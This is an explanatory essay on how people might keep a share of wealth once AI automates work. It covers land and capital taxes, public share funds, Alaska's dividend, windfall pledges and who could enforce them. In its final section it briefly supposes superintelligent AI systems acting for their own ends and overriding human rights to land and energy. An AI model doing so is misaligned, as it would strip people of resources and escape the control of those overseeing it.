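Most taxes reduce the supply of whatever they fall on, because people produce less of something that earns them less. A tax on land doesn't, because the owner can't produce less land. Suppose a field rents for 1,000 a year and the government takes 800. The owner would rather have 200 than leave the field empty, and can't raise the rent because the tenant was already paying as much as the field was worth to them. The field grows the same crops as before, and the government has 800 to give away. The owner bears the whole loss, and at an interest rate of 5 percent, the field's price falls from 20,000 to 4,000.

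In Korinek and Stiglitz's long-run model, the gains from automation go to the owners of fixed resources, which governments can tax without reducing supply. Their most hopeful conclusion is that, as long as such taxes are feasible, machines can replace workers and still leave everyone better off. In the earlier example of people and machines sharing one unit of land, a 56 percent tax on rent, paid out to people, would keep the human population at its original size even if machines owned all the land.

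The tax can't raise more than the rent, however, since nobody would own land that cost more in tax than it earned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimate that natural resources receive only about 5 percent of the world's income. They expect this share to rise towards 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but it could stay low for a long time. Korinek's 2024 model has no such rent to tax, because the economy can make more of every input. A land tax therefore protects people well against machines bidding up the price of land, but much less well against a fall in wages that happens before then.

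It is also hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system, which the owner might not have built if the government had taxed it. The problem is worse for AI companies. Part of their profit may come from market power or a unique dataset, and a tax on that part would not discourage anything. But very high profits may also reward investors for taking a risk on which most of them lost money. Korinek and Stiglitz would also tax the windfall on machines that firms built before automation made them more valuable. Such a tax would do no harm if investors were sure it would happen only once.

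### Resources that people may not sell

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider AI systems that nobody owns, which could offer people good prices for their land. They suggest a human "reservation", in which people keep some of the fixed resources they now own and cannot legally sell them. Rising land prices wouldn't hurt people who already had the land they needed. Because people use energy up, each person would instead get a permanent right to a certain flow of it. Alternatively, people could receive an income that rises with the price of these resources. Korinek lists similar options in his 2018 slides and adds that governments could steer technology.

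Suppose a person needs 10 megawatt-hours a year at a price of 100 each, and the price then rises twentyfold. A fixed payment of 1,000 now buys only half a megawatt-hour. An indexed payment rises to 20,000 and still buys all 10, and somebody who can manage with 8 has 4,000 left for other things. A direct right to the energy is less flexible, but nobody can erode it by choosing a misleading price index. The indexed payment now costs the government twenty times as much, which is a good reason to fund it from a tax on energy or land rents, because these would rise at the same time.

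The history of Native American land shows both the case for banning sales and the disadvantages. In 1887 Congress began dividing land that tribes held in common into individual plots, which the owners could eventually sell. By 1934, Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres. The government, which was supposed to protect the land, caused much of this loss by declaring land surplus and selling it or opening it to settlers. Many owners also sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Congress then stopped the division and restricted sales. This protected the remaining land, but owners have found it hard to borrow money to build on it because a bank can't take the land if they fail to repay.

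### Why a one-time grant fails

A simpler plan would be to give everyone a generous stake at the start and rely on markets after that. Suppose people begin with 90 percent of all wealth, and AI systems or a few owners of AI hold the other 10 percent. People's wealth grows by 5 percent a year, and the other holders' wealth grows by 30 percent. After 20 years, people hold about 11 percent of the total. After 40 years, they hold about 0.2 percent, although their wealth has risen sevenfold.

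They could buy plenty of manufactured goods, especially if automation had made these cheaper, but almost no land. If the price of land rose in line with total wealth, it would go up about 3,600-fold in those 40 years. A household that could once have bought a hectare could then afford about 20 square metres. People who had kept their land would be safe from this, which is why a ban on sales might protect people better than a large sum of money.

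Trammell and Patel give several reasons why growth rates might differ this much. Rich people save a larger share of their income, and large investors can buy into fast-growing private firms that are closed to ordinary savers. Such firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. In the past, accumulating capital eventually lowered the return on it and raised wages, because machines needed workers. Full automation would remove this effect, and even a small difference in saving would lead to enormous inequality over time.

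Treating people as one group also hides how little most of them own. The richest tenth of American households hold 93 percent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1 percent.

### Paying for support when wages shrink

Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a wage tax could raise, as a share of output:

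maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of output, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when take-home pay falls. Suppose ε is 0.5, so that a 10 percent cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5 percent less. A wage tax can then raise at most 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, but less than 10 percent of output when that share is 10 percent. American governments collect about 25 percent of output from all taxes. No wage tax could raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29 percent.

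Public budgets could be strained well before then. Barnett and colleagues calculated their $150,000 payments by assuming that tax revenue would grow in proportion to output. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, find that in Europe it would probably grow more slowly, because governments there tax labour more heavily than capital and automation shifts income towards capital. In their main scenario, automation raises the European Union's output by 12 percent, but public deficits also rise by nearly 1 percent of output if health care, education and other services grow by the roughly 11 percent that people would want. These services could grow by only about 7 percent without adding to the deficit. If foreigners own the new machines, the deficit can rise even if services don't expand, because much of the income escapes domestic taxes.

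Governments could solve this problem by changing tax rates, and Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes. A 100 percent tax on the price of everything people buy takes half of what they spend, which has the same effect as a 50 percent tax on both wages and existing wealth. It doesn't discourage saving, because it falls equally on spending now and later. They would tax AI services, including the tokens (pieces of text) that a language model processes, only when sold to final customers, because taxing firms' use of AI would make production less efficient.

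A consumption tax can't stop wealth from becoming concentrated, though, because owners pay nothing while they reinvest everything. If AI systems absorb most resources for their own purposes, there is also little human consumption left to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the machines directly, much as a forester decides how many trees to cut and how many to leave growing. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax, as a share of the machines' value, equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4 percent.

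Suppose machines are worth 100 and grow by 30 percent a year. A tax that takes half of this growth raises 15 in the first year, while a tax of 4 percent of their value raises 4. But the machines then grow by 15 percent a year under the first tax and by 26 percent under the second. After about 15 years the lower tax raises more each year, and after 20 years it raises about 407 a year compared with 246. Poor people alive today might still prefer the higher tax, since they need the money sooner.

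### The dispute over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel argue for a high, progressive global tax on capital. They accept that it would slow growth but see no other way to keep ownership of machines widely spread. They especially favour taxing large inheritances, which should reduce saving less than other taxes on capital would. People care less about their heirs' money than their own, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

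Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the tax would hurt workers as long as they earned wages. Suppose savers demand a return of 5 percent after tax, and a worker with *k* units of tools produces √*k*. Savers keep adding tools until the last one earns 5 percent, which happens at 100 units. The worker then produces 10 and earns 5 in wages. If the government takes half of all capital income, tools have to earn 10 percent before tax. Savers then provide only 25 units, and the worker produces 5 and earns 2.5. The tax raises 1.25, so even if the worker receives all of it, their income falls from 5 to 3.75. International agreement wouldn't prevent this, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

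This is a strong objection to taxing capital heavily during the transition, when workers still need tools, but a much weaker one after full automation. Wages close to zero can't fall much further, and if investment in machines returns 30 percent, savers who need only 5 percent will keep investing even when a tax takes half the return. The economy would still be smaller than without the tax, but people without capital would have an income they would otherwise lack.

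The effect of a tax also depends on what is taxed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate. If replacing a worker adds 10 to a firm's profit, a 30 percent tax leaves a gain of 7, so the firm still does it. A charge of 12 per robot would stop it. This is consistent with Albrecht's argument because his tax falls on the return that savers require before they will invest, not on profit. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) recommends taxing AI more heavily than other capital once office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs.

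How governments spend tax revenue can matter more than which tax they choose. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a tax on capital reduces inequality in the short run if the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. Inequality falls less if the government subsidises wages instead, and it rises if the government subsidises AI.

Capital can also leave the country. If two countries start with equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, investors can put all their new money into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the second country would have twice as much capital as the first after around a decade if returns are 5 percent, and after a year if they are 100 percent. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere. The country that attracted them might then outgrow the rest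 of the world combined, and could ignore any sanctions meant to make it raise its taxes.

### Public funds that hold shares

A government can also become part-owner of the firms that gain from automation, through a public fund that buys their shares. Korinek and Lockwood suggest setting up such a fund early, as insurance. Its shares will be worth a great deal if AI transforms the economy, and buying them doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on capital does.

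Norway's public fund, which invests the country's oil revenue abroad, owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. It held around $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 per resident. But its rules bar it from investing in nearly all privately held firms, where Trammell and Patel expect much of the growth to be. A country without oil would also need another source of money to buy shares. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large American companies give up 2.5 percent of their value each year in shares. All adult citizens would receive these shares and the revenue from a land tax.

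The table returns to the people who start with 90 percent of wealth, and shows what different policies would do to their share. It assumes that the owners of the other 10 percent spend nothing and that they pay any tax at the end of each year:

| Policy | People's share after 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.2% |
| 4% annual tax on the faster-growing wealth, which people save at 5% | 35% | 21% |
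| The same tax, paid in shares that people keep | 61% | 80% |
| No tax, but people start with a ninth of their wealth in the faster-growing assets | 53% | 50% |
| The same, but people spend 5% of those assets each year | 32% | 12% |

Owning the right assets makes more difference than anything else in the table. A fund could protect people's share without any tax if it held enough of the fastest-growing firms from the start, but nobody knows in advance which firms those will be. Spending is a harder problem, as the last row shows. People need to spend some of their wealth to live, and if the other owners don't, a fund that pays even a modest dividend gradually falls behind. A fund combined with a tax could pay for both present consumption and a lasting share.

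### The Alaska dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year in recent decades. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment trends before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17 percent. They suggest that some people may work less when they receive the money, but residents also spend it locally, which creates jobs.

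Larger payments might have a larger effect. In an American experiment that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, a thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Their employment rate was about 2 percentage points lower than a comparison group's, and they worked a little over an hour less a week. Because few other people in the same towns received money, the experiment couldn't detect the local spending effect that Jones and Marinescu describe.

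These results suggest that modest payments wouldn't make people stop working during a transition. They can't show what would happen if the payments were enough to live on comfortably for life. After full automation, whether people worked would hardly affect output, since machines would do the work.

Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's Permanent Fund, but not the annual dividend paid to residents. In 2016 the state was short of money because oil prices had fallen, and the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The dividend is popular because nearly every voter receives it, but that didn't protect it when the government wanted the money for something else. People who lived entirely on such a payment would need a stronger guarantee.

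### Advance pledges of windfall profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford, proposes that companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if these ever exceed a certain share of the world's output. Companies should find it easy to sign before anybody knows whether they will make such profits, because most will never owe anything.

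Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and a company pledges 1 percent of its profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, 20 percent of those between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and half of anything above that. With profits of $2 trillion, far more than any company has ever made, it would owe $209 billion, or about $26 for each person in the world. With profits of $20 trillion, a fifth of world output, it would owe $6.8 trillion, or about $850 each. The pledge would do little for most people unless one company came to dominate the world economy, and the pledge would be hardest to enforce against a company that powerful.

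Korinek and Stiglitz offer a justification for such pledges. If everyone could have bought insurance before knowing who would gain from AI, workers would have insured themselves against losing their wages, and the eventual winners would now be paying them. No such market exists, so redistribution takes its place. A pledge comes close to this insurance if companies sign it while it is still uncertain who will gain.

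OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can weaken. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, about 26 percent of which went to the nonprofit. This very large stake could be worth more to the nonprofit than the old arrangement if profits stay below the old cap. But investors now share in gains of any size, and the change came just as the company was becoming valuable enough for the cap to matter.

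### Drexler's case for sharing

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that every party could find sharing attractive if the expected gains were large enough. The title comes from the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that benefits some people and harms nobody.

To illustrate his reasoning, suppose two parties each hold one unit of resources and value every doubling equally. Without growth, seizing everything gains one doubling. If a failed attempt costs the attacker half of what it has, or one doubling, an attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50 percent. Now suppose cooperation would make both parties a thousand times richer, and a party that attacks and fails also misses out on this growth. Sharing is worth about ten doublings and winning everything is worth about eleven, so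 an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 92 percent.

Growth also makes it easier for the stronger party to be generous. If the total grows 1,000-fold and the stronger party keeps 99 percent, the weaker one still gets 20 times what it had when it owned half of the original total. Giving up that 1 percent sets the stronger party back by about a seventieth of a doubling of its resources.

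If the parties value resources linearly instead, the thousandfold growth leaves the threshold at about 50 percent. The argument also assumes that conflict puts the growth at risk. A party that was certain to win would gain an extra doubling without risk, however rich it already was. Drexler's argument is most convincing early on, while nobody can be sure of winning. As the bargaining models showed, an agreement made then might still break later if one side became much stronger. A weaker party with 1 percent of all wealth could buy only about 1 percent of the land, even if it had become far richer in other goods.

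### Who could enforce the sharing

All these schemes need somebody who can make the owners of AI, or AI systems themselves, give up resources they would rather keep. The schemes differ in what the enforcer must control:

| Scheme | What enforcement requires | How owners could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Land tax | Control of the territory | Move production to the sea or to space |
| Capital tax | Agreement among many countries | Invest where the tax is lower |
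| Public fund | Courts that protect shareholders | Move the profitable work to a new firm that the fund doesn't own |
| Windfall pledge | Courts that uphold the contract | Reorganise the company or renegotiate |
| Reserved land or energy | Power to defend the supply | Seize it |

A tax that looks small can give owners a strong reason to resist it. An owner who pays 4 percent of their wealth every year for 20 years ends up with 44 percent of what they would otherwise have had. If they value wealth linearly, they would gain on average from resisting the tax, even with a 55 percent risk of losing everything. Avoiding a single 4 percent payment would not justify that risk.

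Barnett and colleagues doubt that the rich could block redistribution, partly because research finds that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. But today's governments rely on human officials, police officers and soldiers, whose cooperation the rich can't take for granted. Trammell and Patel recognise that a ruling group with an obedient army of robots could suppress a revolt without popular support. They think democracy could survive anyway, because people no longer needed for production might still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say. A reader commenting on their essay replies that the biological weapons they mention would be much more dangerous to people than to data centres, and that a government would have every reason to control a population that could make such weapons. This seems right, and a society that depended on such threats would be dangerous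 to live in.

If AI systems act for their own ends, the enforcer must be able to overrule them too. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that their proposals for a reservation, energy rights and indexed incomes all assume that superintelligent systems won't use their powers to override these rights. One reader expects AI systems to end up owning most capital even if they break no laws, because they would understand new kinds of assets sooner than human investors.

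Governments can do more about this before such systems exist than afterwards, because they can still tax the owners of AI, buy shares and decide who controls power stations. A power station that people run themselves would be safer than a promise of electricity from somebody else, since someone would have to attack it to cut off the supply, not just break a promise. People would still need a way to defend it.
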